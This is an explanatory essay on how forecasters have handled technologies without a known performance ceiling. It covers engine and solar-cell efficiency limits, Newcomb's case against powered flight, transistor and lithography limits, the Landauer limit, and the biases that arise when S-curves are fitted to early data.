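# How forecasters have handled technologies with no known theoretical ceiling

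## What a ceiling is and what forecasters use it for

Technology forecasting means predicting what a machine, material or process will be able to do, by when, and at what cost. People have done it for over a century, but the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the structured discipline to the years after the Second World War, when the American government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. Forecasting is easiest when physics sets a known limit on performance, because the forecaster then knows where progress must stop. For several of the most important technologies of the last 130 years, nobody knew the limit when they needed a forecast.

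Powered flight is the oldest of these. In the 1890s experimenters could measure lift and how much power an engine produced for its weight, but they did not know whether any engine would be light enough to carry itself and a pilot. The astronomer Simon Newcomb still doubted powered flight in print in 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew.

For computer chips, the usual measure is the number of components on one chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected this number forward in 1965, when nobody could say how small a transistor could get and still work.

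The measure for DNA sequencing is the cost of reading a genome, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked since 2001. The limit on this cost is a floor, and nobody knew where it was or how long the cost would keep falling at its early pace.

Physicists have worked on controlled fusion since about 1950, and they compare the energy a device releases with the energy they put in. They know how much energy the reaction yields, but they did not know how hard it would be to build a machine that produces more than it consumes.

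Artificial intelligence raises the same problem today, and some of the forecasts about it are now old enough to check.

### Four kinds of limit

A theoretical ceiling is the most that the laws of nature allow on a given measure, whatever the design. In *Multi-Junction Solar Cells Paving the Way for Super High-Efficiency*, Yamaguchi, Dimroth and colleagues give the ceiling for turning sunlight into electricity as 93.5%, known as the Landsberg efficiency. Nobody will build a device that reaches this limit, because it would deliver its power infinitely slowly.

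A design limit is the most that one design or material can reach. An ordinary silicon solar cell cannot convert more than 29.5% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, because in silicon some of the energy that electrons absorb from light passes to other electrons and is lost as heat. That limit does not apply to cells made of other materials or with several layers.

An economic limit is the best performance that buyers will pay for. Six-layer solar cells made from compounds such as gallium arsenide have reached 39.2% efficiency in ordinary sunlight, but they are still too expensive for rooftops. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite an estimate that a 30% efficient cell can cost 3.5 times as much as a 15% efficient cell of the same area without changing the cost of the whole installation, because the better cell needs less of everything else. Cheaper manufacturing moves this limit, so it is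 a poor basis for a long forecast. For this reason, Paoli and Cullen (2019), in *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency*, object to the common practice of treating the best product on the market as the upper bound. They argue that this works for a few years but misleads over decades, because better products keep coming to market.

A measurement ceiling is the highest value a test or scale can register, such as 100% on an exam. Two candidates with full marks may differ enormously in ability without any difference in their scores. Market share also has a ceiling of 100%, but knowing the ceiling doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979) fitted curves to the shares of wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power in about 300 cases. They forecast a fairly rapid phase-out of coal, which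 still supplies roughly a quarter of the world's energy.

### Engines and solar cells: forecasting with a known limit

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the most that any engine can get from heat. The modern formula is

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the hot source and Tc that of the surroundings, both in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). According to MIT News, the best steam engines of Carnot's day managed about 3%. Gas-fired power plants now reach 40% or more against a Carnot limit of about 51%, and car engines reach 20% or less against 37%. Lumen Learning's *Carnot’s Perfect Heat Engine* puts the practical best at around 0.7 of the limit. Power plants are already past that mark and cars are well short of it, so a forecaster should expect more from cars.

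The MIT physicist Robert Jaffe applies the same reasoning to engineering. Someone with a 35% efficient engine should probably leave it alone if the maximum efficiency is 50%, but could gain a good deal by improving it if the maximum is 80%.

Carnot's formula doesn't set a limit on how hot the source can be. With surroundings at 20°C, a source at 120°C allows an efficiency of at most 25%, and one at 1,200°C allows at most 80%. So the forecaster still has to predict which temperatures future materials will survive.

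Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, made the ceiling an explicit forecasting tool. In *Energy Systems* (1978), he expressed the efficiency of engines since the early eighteenth century as a share of the thermodynamic maximum and fitted an S-curve (growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off) with its top at 100%. On that curve, engines take about 300 years to go from 1% to 50%. Marchetti thought the pattern was steady enough for dependable long-range prediction, though a good fit to past data is weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

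Solar cells have a similar ceiling, the Shockley–Queisser limit, which William Shockley and Hans Queisser derived in 1961. A semiconductor absorbs only light particles with energy above a threshold called its bandgap. Particles below the threshold pass through, and those above it lose their excess energy as heat. A low bandgap therefore loses more energy as heat, while a high one lets more light through unabsorbed. At the best bandgap, after allowing for the light that any cell must re-emit, the maximum efficiency is 33.7% according to the trade magazine pv Europe, or 32–33% according to Yamaguchi and colleagues.

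This is a design limit, though solar researchers often call it fundamental, because it applies only to cells with a single light-absorbing junction. A tandem cell, which stacks two materials with different bandgaps, has a higher limit of about 43% for silicon topped with perovskite, a family of cheap crystals. The limit for an infinite stack is 86.8%. The Dutch physics institute AMOLF tracks the records, and its *Detailed Balance (DB) Charts* for July 2026 show how close each design has come to its limit.

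| Design | Limit | Best cell, July 2026 | Share of limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon, one junction | 29.5% | 28.1% | 95% |
| Any material, one junction | 33.7% | 29.1% (gallium arsenide) | 86% |
| Perovskite on silicon | about 43% | 35.2% | 82% |

Researchers compare a design with its theoretical limit to find out where it loses energy. *Photovoltaic materials*, by Polman, Knight and colleagues, does this for 16 kinds of solar cell to separate those that handle light badly from those that collect charge badly.

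Forecasters use ceilings to predict when a design will stop improving. In *Limit for industrial c-Si solar cells reached in 2030*, Libal and Kopecek extended the efficiency trend of factory-made silicon cells until it met the limit of about 29%, and expected silicon to be combined with other materials after that. The shift to these combined cells, called tandems, has happened, but the 2030 date looks too early because factories would have just four years to beat the best silicon cell any laboratory has yet made.

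In a newer forecast, reported in pv magazine's *Solar module efficiency could exceed 35% by 2050* (2026), Andreas Bett, director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, expects tandem modules (complete panels) to pass 35% efficiency by mid-century. No single-junction panel could do that, so the limit determines the choice of design. It is little help in predicting the date, and 2050 may be cautious, since pv Europe already reports a certified tandem module at 31.4%.

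### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in every period. It then takes a fixed time to double, however large it has become. If x₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after t years is

x = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 41% a year, 32-fold in a decade and about 1,000-fold in two decades. When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years.

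On an ordinary chart, such a quantity stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 to 10 is as far as 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log x = log x₀ + (t/T) log 2, a straight line that is steeper when the doubling time T is shorter.

Forecasters can measure how much a ceiling matters by the number of doublings left below it. Gilli and Nakicenovic, in *Rendement energetique et exergetique du systeme energetique global et regional*, estimated that the world's energy use was about 10% as efficient as thermodynamics allows, with efficiency improving by about 1% a year. That leaves a little over three doublings of about 70 years each, so someone forecasting the next twenty years could nearly ignore the ceiling.

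People are tempted to extend a straight line on a logarithmic chart, sometimes past what the mathematics allows. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams derived a general law of acceleration from the doubling rate of coal extraction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But exponential growth is finite at every date. Reaching infinity by a given date requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, which is a far stronger assumption.

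### What "no known ceiling" can mean

The phrase covers three situations, and they call for different methods.

Some technologies have a known physical ceiling that is too far away to help forecasters. Marchetti put the thermodynamic efficiency of 1978 computers at around one ten-billionth of the maximum. Reaching the maximum would take about 33 doublings, or 66 years even if efficiency doubled every two years. A curve that far below its ceiling has not begun to bend, so forecasters can't estimate the ceiling from the data. Engineers will run into nearer obstacles, such as the heat from tightly packed circuits, long before they reach the ceiling.

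In other cases a limit presumably exists, but nobody can locate it. AI capability is the clearest example, because there is no agreed measure of it to which a physical limit could apply. Fisher and Severini attribute much of the disagreement about AI's future to beliefs about how technology develops in general. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that its successors keep total growth exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the weaker claim that superintelligence is likely if present trends continue and it proves feasible. Fisher and Severini conclude that such disputes are more philosophical than technical. That seems right about the distant end point but too pessimistic about the next few years, because people can forecast that AI will reach a particular score by a particular date and then check the result.

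Fusion belongs to neither group, because the unknown is how hard it is to reach a threshold, and progress short of that threshold produces no electricity to sell.

### Judging a forecasting method

Accuracy is a better basis for comparing forecasting methods than usefulness to decision makers, because almost any forecast, however wrong, can be said to have informed somebody's decision. The National Research Council argues that accuracy is the wrong test, and that a good forecast is one that decision makers can act on. Planners may reasonably feel that way, but three checks on accuracy are more useful for comparing methods.

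One is the error of the central forecast, the single value the forecaster thinks most representative. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), measure it on the logarithm of cost, so predicting $10 when the price turns out to be $20 is as large an error as predicting $20 when it turns out to be $10. They also scale each error by how erratic the technology's cost has been, which lets them pool very different technologies in one test.

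Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of a hundred events, about ninety should occur. A method with accurate central estimates can still be poorly calibrated if its ranges are too narrow. For anyone planning against bad outcomes, narrow ranges are often a worse fault than inaccurate central estimates.

Waiting decades for results is impractical, so researchers also run hindcasts, in which they apply a method only to data up to a past date and check its predictions against what followed. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond and colleagues usually applied the method to six years of data, made every forecast they could check, and repeated this for each of the other periods in the record. They then compared the spread of errors with the spread their model implied,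 which tests calibration as well as accuracy.

Hindcasts make a method look more reliable than it is in some ways. Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster knew future production in advance, which no real forecaster does. They also point out that errors for one technology overlap. Forecasts for 2000 made in 1990 and in 1991 are affected by most of the same surprises, so a hundred errors provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests would. Anyone who designs a method today also knows roughly what happened in the past.

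### Famous wrong predictions

Popular writing on this subject relies instead on lists of experts who said something could not be done. Many of the entries are false. In the best known, Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, supposedly announced in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented." Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced the line from a 1985 advertising campaign to a 1984 book of expert blunders, which had copied it from a 1981 book that gave no source. Duell's actual report for 1899 asked Congress to help inventors and showed patents rising from 435 in 1837 to 25,527. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, still found no significant evidence for the story.

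Other popular quotations are also unsupported or incomplete. The technology columnist David Pogue found no evidence that Bill Gates said 640K of memory was enough for anybody, and Gizmodo found none that IBM's Thomas Watson predicted a world market for five computers. The mathematician John von Neumann is often quoted as saying that computing seemed to have reached its limits, but Gizmodo notes that he went on to warn that such statements tend to sound silly within five years.

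The University of St Andrews' history site MacTutor quotes Lord Kelvin as saying a version of "heavier than air flying machines are impossible", but according to Today in Science History the remark has no known authentic source. MacTutor also carries an 1896 letter in which Kelvin professed "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". The letter gives no time frame or probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

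Checking every quotation would not fix the larger problem, which is selection. Suppose experts made 1,000 predictions and got 20 wrong, or made 25 and got 20 wrong. An editor collecting mistakes would print the same 20 in both cases, and the reader could not tell whether the experts were usually right or usually wrong. Estimating an error rate also requires the correct predictions, which are rarely reprinted.

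## Deriving a limit from physics: flight and chips

When nobody knows a technology's ceiling, a forecaster can try to calculate one. The forecaster chooses a design, such as a steam-powered aeroplane, and finds the physical quantity that will stop it from improving, such as its weight. They then calculate the best performance that quantity allows and treat the result as a limit on the goal itself, concluding, for example, that people cannot fly because this aeroplane cannot carry a person.

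The first three steps are ordinary engineering, and forecasters have often done them well. They have usually gone wrong at the fourth, where they treat the limit of one design as a theoretical ceiling. That step is valid only if every other design would meet the same obstacle, and nobody can check designs that do not exist yet.

### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb made the most careful calculation of a physical limit on flight. He published it in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 and again in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

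In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large in every dimension. Weight depends on volume, so the larger machine weighs eight times as much. Lift depends on wing area, which is only four times as great. The larger engine would have more than four times the power but less than eight. Thinner parts would save weight but be too weak. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would fly first, and he saw the same pattern in animals. Insects fly easily, while the condor, one of the heaviest birds, was said to struggle after a large meal.

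The 1903 essay, which appears in Project Gutenberg's *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, gives an example detailed enough to work through. In it, an inventor builds a machine that fits in a watch case and can carry one button. Newcomb estimated that a copy twice the size would carry two or three buttons, and certainly no more than four.

Suppose it carries three. The original machine must then weigh a quarter as much as a button. Call its weight 1 and the button's weight 4, so that the wings can lift 5 in total. At s times the original size, the wings lift 5s² and the machine weighs s³, which leaves

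load = 5s² − s³

| Size | Total lift | Weight of machine | Left for load | Buttons carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 45 | 27 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 |

The load peaks at about 4.6 buttons, when the machine is three and a third times its original size, so enlarging it will never allow it to carry a passenger. At five times its original size, it can lift only itself.

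That result is sound for one design, but Newcomb went much further. He thought he had proved, as thoroughly as anyone can prove a physical fact, that no combination of known materials, machinery and power sources could make a practical machine for long flights. He allowed for exceptions, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel together with a new power source, or a way to reverse gravity.

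Newcomb also argued from history. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years, and he believed that problems unsolved for so long are almost never solved without a new scientific discovery. Some are never solved, such as squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for centuries before proving it impossible. By contrast, nobody in 1800 had been dreaming of the great inventions of the nineteenth century, such as the railway and the telegraph. This argument is a reasonable answer to people who say that past wonders make anything possible, but it is weak evidence about a problem on which engineers have recently started to make progress, as they had with flight.

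The Wrights' first flights were too short to disprove Newcomb's claim about long distances, but Harry Atwood disproved it in 1911 by flying from St. Louis to New York in stages. His aeroplane needed neither a new metal nor control over gravity. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reprinted Newcomb's sentence beside the news.

### The premises that failed

The calculation assumed that the larger machine would have the same shape as the smaller one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could avoid the problem by combining many small lifting surfaces. Newcomb agreed, and joked that enough hummingbirds could carry a party of people through the air, but he still applied his conclusion to every known form of machinery.

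In his 1901 article, Newcomb wrote that a machine able to carry a man would need a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Octave Chanute, a railway and bridge engineer, had already found another way to make wings stiff. His 1896 glider had two wings, one above the other, braced like a truss bridge. The depth of the frame made it rigid, so the wings could be light. The Wrights adapted this arrangement for their 1901 glider, which had 308 square feet (29 square metres) of wing, about a fourteenth of the area of Newcomb's sheet. It carried a man 389 feet in August 1901, a month before Newcomb's article came out.

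Newcomb's rule also holds speed constant. Lift increases with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size can make up for its extra weight by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb acknowledged this in the 1903 essay, writing that a plane moving fast enough could bear "any required weight". He dismissed the idea because he could not see how a fast machine would land. Once it stopped, he wrote, its owner would fall "a dead mass". But people had been landing without engines for a decade, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides between 1891 and 1896. Lilienthal died in a crash, so Newcomb was right to worry about safety, but his objection was that landing might be impossible.

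Flying faster takes more power, so engine weight matters. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), a lecture Wilbur Wright gave to a society of engineers in Chicago, includes Chanute's introductory remarks. Chanute said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier. By 1901, he said, steam engines weighed as little as 10 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines, which burn their fuel inside the cylinder, weighed 12.5 to 15.

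Another of Chanute's papers, in The Popular Science Monthly (1904), shows why this mattered. In experiments, powered models had supported 30 to 55 pounds per horsepower. An engine that weighed 60 pounds per horsepower could not have lifted itself, while one that weighed 10 left 20 to 45 pounds per horsepower for the wings, fuel and pilot. Doubts about engines were justified in 1886 but out of date by 1901. In his 1903 essay, Newcomb considered steam and electricity but didn't mention the petrol engine, which the Wrights used two months later.

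Newcomb was also wrong to see weight as the obstacle. He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Two tests had already contradicted him when he wrote this. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, tested an 8,000-pound steam-driven machine with a crew of three, and it produced enough lift to break the rail meant to hold it down. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model with a fifteen-foot wingspan for about three-quarters of a mile.

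Large machines could lift themselves. Maxim's problem was control, and Chanute thought Clément Ader, a French inventor whose machine failed in 1897, had the same problem. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What Were They Thinking?*, the Wrights' Flyer was the first powered aeroplane whose pilot could control all three ways an aircraft can turn: nose up or down, nose left or right, and one wing up or down. No calculation of weight and lift could have shown whether a pilot could do that.

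People accepted the argument for longer than it deserved because of Newcomb's reputation. *They Wouldn't Believe* gives his reputation as one reason Americans disbelieved the first reports of the Wrights' flights.

### Kelvin and the New York Times

Lord Kelvin's letter about flight, by contrast, contains no calculation. Pritchard's *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow* prints it in full. Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who had been lifting people with kites, had invited Kelvin to join Britain's Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined, writing that he had no faith in anything but balloons and no "expectation of good results from any of the trials we hear of". This was a poor judgment of the experiments under way in 1896, the year of Langley's successful models and Chanute's gliders. Kelvin used no physics, so his letter is not a test of whether physics can set a limit on flight.

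The New York Times did give an argument, in an editorial published two days after a full-sized machine of Langley's fell into the Potomac River on launch on 7 October 1903. The editorial called the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco". IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* quotes its reasoning that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and one with no wings needed ten thousand, then engineers would need far longer. News Talk 1130's *The Arrogant Prediction* (2022) quotes its conclusion that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine "in from one million to ten million years". Even that depended on their overcoming the relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials, the same obstacle Newcomb had raised.

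The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. The figure was obviously a joke, so it makes little sense to score it as a forecast that was wrong by a million years. But the reasoning behind it was bad, because evolution has no target and works by small changes over generations, so the time it took to produce wings can't be used to estimate how long engineers need. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts that after Langley's second failure in December, a week before the Wrights succeeded, the newspaper advised him to stop wasting his time and money.

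Animals are better evidence of what is possible than of how long it will take to build. In a legal deposition quoted by Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright said that he and his brother came to believe in human flight partly because thousands of animals with very different bodies could fly. If so many designs work, flight is unlikely to depend on a feature unique to birds. Newcomb had already objected that a bird does not have to carry a 150-pound passenger. He was right, so someone still had to test human flight with gliders.

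### Chanute's measurements and Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Chanute tracked progress on each part of the problem separately. In 1894, according to Short's *Flight is Not Improbable* (2015), he listed ten things a flying machine would need, including a light motor, a propeller, enough wing area, balance, steering and a safe way to land. In 1895 he paid an assistant to build three wing shapes and test them on a moving bicycle, and the next year he began experimenting with gliders that carried a person.

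This approach let Chanute see which obstacles were shrinking. Engine weight had fallen sixfold in fifteen years, and glider pilots were getting better control. Lilienthal balanced by shifting his body, which limited him to about 151 square feet of wing. The Wrights twisted the wings instead and could control twice that area. By 1903 they had made thousands of glides and could hover in a strong wind for more than a minute. In 1901 Chanute told the engineers that there was "some hope" of eventual flight for limited purposes, once somebody solved the problem of stability. He was right about both the prospect and the remaining obstacle, but he gave no date, which made his forecast easier to get right.

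Wilbur Wright agreed with him about the obstacle. In the same 1901 lecture, he said that builders already knew how to make adequate wings and engines, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody worked out balance and steering. But he had been much gloomier in private a few weeks earlier. The brothers' new glider had produced far less lift than the published tables predicted, and they suspected an error in the tables.

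In a speech in Paris in November 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". They were flying two years later, and he said the shock had made him avoid predictions ever since. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* gives two other versions. Wilbur once wrote that he had said it would not happen in their lifetime, and Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. In all three versions, the person who understood the problem best and was closest to solving it was badly wrong about the date, because knowing what the obstacles are is a different skill from estimating how long they will take to remove.

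Chanute did worse when he gave up measurement for Newcomb's kind of reasoning. On 30 December 1903, thirteen days after the Wrights' first flights, he read a paper that praised them. He thought aeroplanes would be useful for sport and war, but "they are not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He relied on Newcomb's rule that, for the same design, weight grows with the cube of size and wing area with the square. Chanute saw that faster aircraft would need less wing but thought the gain would be too small to matter. He also expected that aircraft could not carry enough fuel for long journeys. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919, and airliners now carry several hundred people.

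Newcomb moved his limit in the same way. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he now accepted that people could fly but denied that flying would ever matter to commerce. He argued that an aeroplane could carry more only with more wing area, which would soon make it unmanageable. An airship, which floats, would need to be half a mile long to compete with an ocean steamer, he said. He also ruled out the aeroplane as a weapon, but air forces were dropping bombs from aeroplanes within ten years.

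### Limits to transistors and lithography

Chip engineers have done similar calculations with better data. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, at the California Institute of Technology, worked out how small a MOS transistor could be. A MOS transistor, the type that nearly all chips now use, is a switch in which the voltage on a terminal called the gate controls the current through a silicon channel between two other terminals, the source and the drain. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel.

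Two problems together set a transistor's minimum size. If the channel is too short, the electric field from the drain reaches the source, and current flows even when the gate should be blocking it. Adding impurities to the silicon prevents this, but the gate then needs a stronger field to switch the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the insulation. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated that the channel could shrink to about a tenth of the length of the smallest then in use before it became impossible to avoid both problems.

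In 1972 that was an encouraging result, because it meant that engineers had plenty of room for improvement. Manufacturers passed the calculated limit by the end of the 1990s and kept going. The physics in the 1972 calculation still applied, but engineers changed the transistor. They lowered the operating voltage, which weakened the fields, and thinned the insulation until it was only a few atoms thick and electrons began to leak through it. In 2007 Intel started replacing the silicon dioxide in this layer with a hafnium-based material, which can be thicker and still give the gate the same control. A few years later the company reshaped the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, which shields it better from the drain.

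Lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, has a similar history. From the late 1970s engineers repeatedly forecast that it would stop working at some size not far below the current one, at first around one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). The limit comes from the way light spreads out as it passes through a lens:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

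The half-pitch is half the distance from one line in a repeating pattern to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Engineers could change each quantity in the formula. Light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a lens in air with an aperture of 0.93 give a limit of about 52 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the silicon raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres even with an aperture of 0.33. These limits apply to a single exposure, so splitting a pattern between several exposures avoids them.

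Igor Markov, a computer scientist then at the University of Michigan, reviewed the limits to computing in *Nature* in 2014, including some that engineers had got around. He distinguished tight limits, which real devices can approach, from loose ones, which are too far from practice to constrain engineers. A tight limit is more useful to an engineer, but it usually depends on more assumptions about the design, so it is easier to get around.

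The best defence of the method is that the calculation for a fixed design is often correct, and its assumptions give a list of things to change. Newcomb was right that a toy cannot simply be enlarged into an airliner, and Chanute warned that a design for a small model may be useless at full size. The same reasoning led Newcomb to see that airships, unlike aeroplanes, gain from being large, because their lift grows with volume. By the 1930s, passenger airships more than 200 metres long were crossing the Atlantic. A forecaster who derives a limit should therefore ask which of its assumptions engineers are already changing, and how quickly. For flight, the first thing to check would have been how fast engines were getting lighter.

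### The Landauer limit

At least one limit on computing holds for every kind of transistor. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 27°C the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. This limit is a theoretical ceiling because no choice of material or shape changes it.

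Chips still use far more energy than the Landauer minimum. As a rough guide, a small logic gate and its wiring might have a capacitance (a measure of how much charge they hold) of 0.1 femtofarads and run at 0.7 volts. Switching the gate would then take about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 8,500 times the minimum. That leaves room for about 13 doublings of efficiency, unless other obstacles stop progress first.

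Even this ceiling applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation in reversible steps, without erasing anything. Such a machine could use less energy per step than Landauer's minimum if it ran slowly enough.

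## Estimating the ceiling by fitting an S-curve

Newcomb and the chip engineers calculated limits from the physics of a particular design. Other forecasters estimate the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to a technology's past figures and reading off the level at which the curve flattens. The method requires no theory of how the technology works, so people have applied it to oil production, epidemics, Nobel prizes and, more recently, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

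The commonest S-curve is the logistic:

y′ = k y (1 − y/L)

Here y is the level reached and y′ is the amount gained per year. The curve has three parameters: k is the growth rate while y is tiny, L is the ceiling, and the third places the curve in time, either as a starting value or as the date of the inflection point. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Annual gains are largest at the inflection point, when y reaches half of L, and shrink towards zero as y approaches L.

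### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Dividing the equation by y gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − y/L). The ceiling affects this rate only through y/L, so a technology at 2% of its ceiling grows at 98% of the rate it would have with no ceiling. A few years of data are enough to estimate k, but to estimate L the forecaster has to detect the 2% reduction in growth rate, and few records of technical progress are that precise.

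Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and have a growth rate of 0.35 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| 15 | 66 | 160 | 191 |
| 20 | 92 | 523 | 1,097 |

After six years they are 6% apart, which ordinary measurement error could hide. After twenty, one is nearly six times the other.

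A real forecaster is worse off, because the growth rate k is also unknown. If the technology with the higher ceiling has a k of 0.34 instead of 0.35, the two curves stay within 1.5% of each other for the first six years, but by year twenty they still reach 92 and 473.

A wrong ceiling affects a forecast's dates less than its levels. In the original example, the inflection point comes after 13 years with the lower ceiling and after 20 with the higher one, so a tenfold error in the ceiling moves it by less than seven years. A forecaster can therefore estimate roughly when growth will slow even if their estimate of the ceiling is far off.

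In 2021, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Rei England pointed out that an S-curve's growth and slowdown come from different terms in its equation, so data on one provide little information about the other. They showed that S-curves can be identical until they reach half their ceiling and then diverge. Even when S-curves fitted completed histories well, forecasts tended to be poor unless the data covered both sides of the inflection point.

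Even when forecasters date the inflection point correctly, their estimate of the ceiling depends on which S-curve they fit. The logistic curve has its inflection point at 50% of the ceiling, while the Gompertz, another popular S-curve, has it at 37%. If annual gains peak when a technology stands at 50, the ceiling is 100 under the logistic and 136 under the Gompertz. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth models from the literature and tried them on simulated data. They found it easier to identify a group of plausible models than the best one, so they combined forecasts from several.

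### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, is one of the method's strongest supporters and had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves by then.

In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias by generating thousands of artificial S-curves with a known ceiling, adding random noise, and fitting a curve to only the early part of each. When the fit covered the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 0.4 times the true value, while the estimated growth rate was about right. The ceiling estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

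Those results came from a fitting method that matched the noise in the data. The more common method, which minimises squared errors in the raw figures, gave a better median of 0.7 but was unstable, with the middle half of its estimates ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

One reason for the low estimates is that proportional growth on a logistic curve can only fall. A nearby ceiling can therefore explain recent figures that are low by chance, but no ceiling can explain figures that are high by chance. Sandberg and colleagues fitted S-curves to a simulated epidemic and found that the fitted inflection points clustered near the date of the forecast, so someone who refitted the curve every month would keep concluding that growth was about to slow.

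Wagenvoort proposes correcting the fitted ceiling using the growth rate and noise, which can be estimated from early data. The forecaster simulates many curves with those values, measures how far their fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and scales up the original estimate to match. On artificial data covering 5% of the curve, the median corrected estimate was about equal to the true ceiling, and the middle half of estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling.

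When Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar power, it gave about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. But the correction requires the forecaster to know what kind of noise the data contain, and it works less well when noise is high. The solar record is about five times as noisy as the main simulations.

### Modis's defence and its conditions

The best-known defence of S-curves is also a simulation. Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994). If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the fit gave the ceiling to within 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis later recalled the confidence level as 95%.

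That is a useful level of accuracy, but the rule is hard to apply because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. After 13 years, the two technologies in the example above stand at 49 and 87, but the first has covered about half of its curve and the second less than a tenth. The simulated data also came from logistic curves, so the 20% applies only to things that grow that way.

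Modis answers the second objection in the 2007 article by asking for something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, such as a product whose market will eventually fill up. Failing that, he accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as evidence of logistic growth. Sales meet the first condition more easily than performance does. A product can run out of new customers, but it is hard to name a limited resource that runs out as the number of components on a chip grows.

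The forecaster also has to decide what to count. Modis fitted one curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He thinks the first is right if Microsoft will last and the second if it is a passing phenomenon, so to choose between them the forecaster must already have a view of the company's future, which the curve was supposed to predict. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating cumulative totals, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable, and thinks overconfidence is a particular danger with young technologies.

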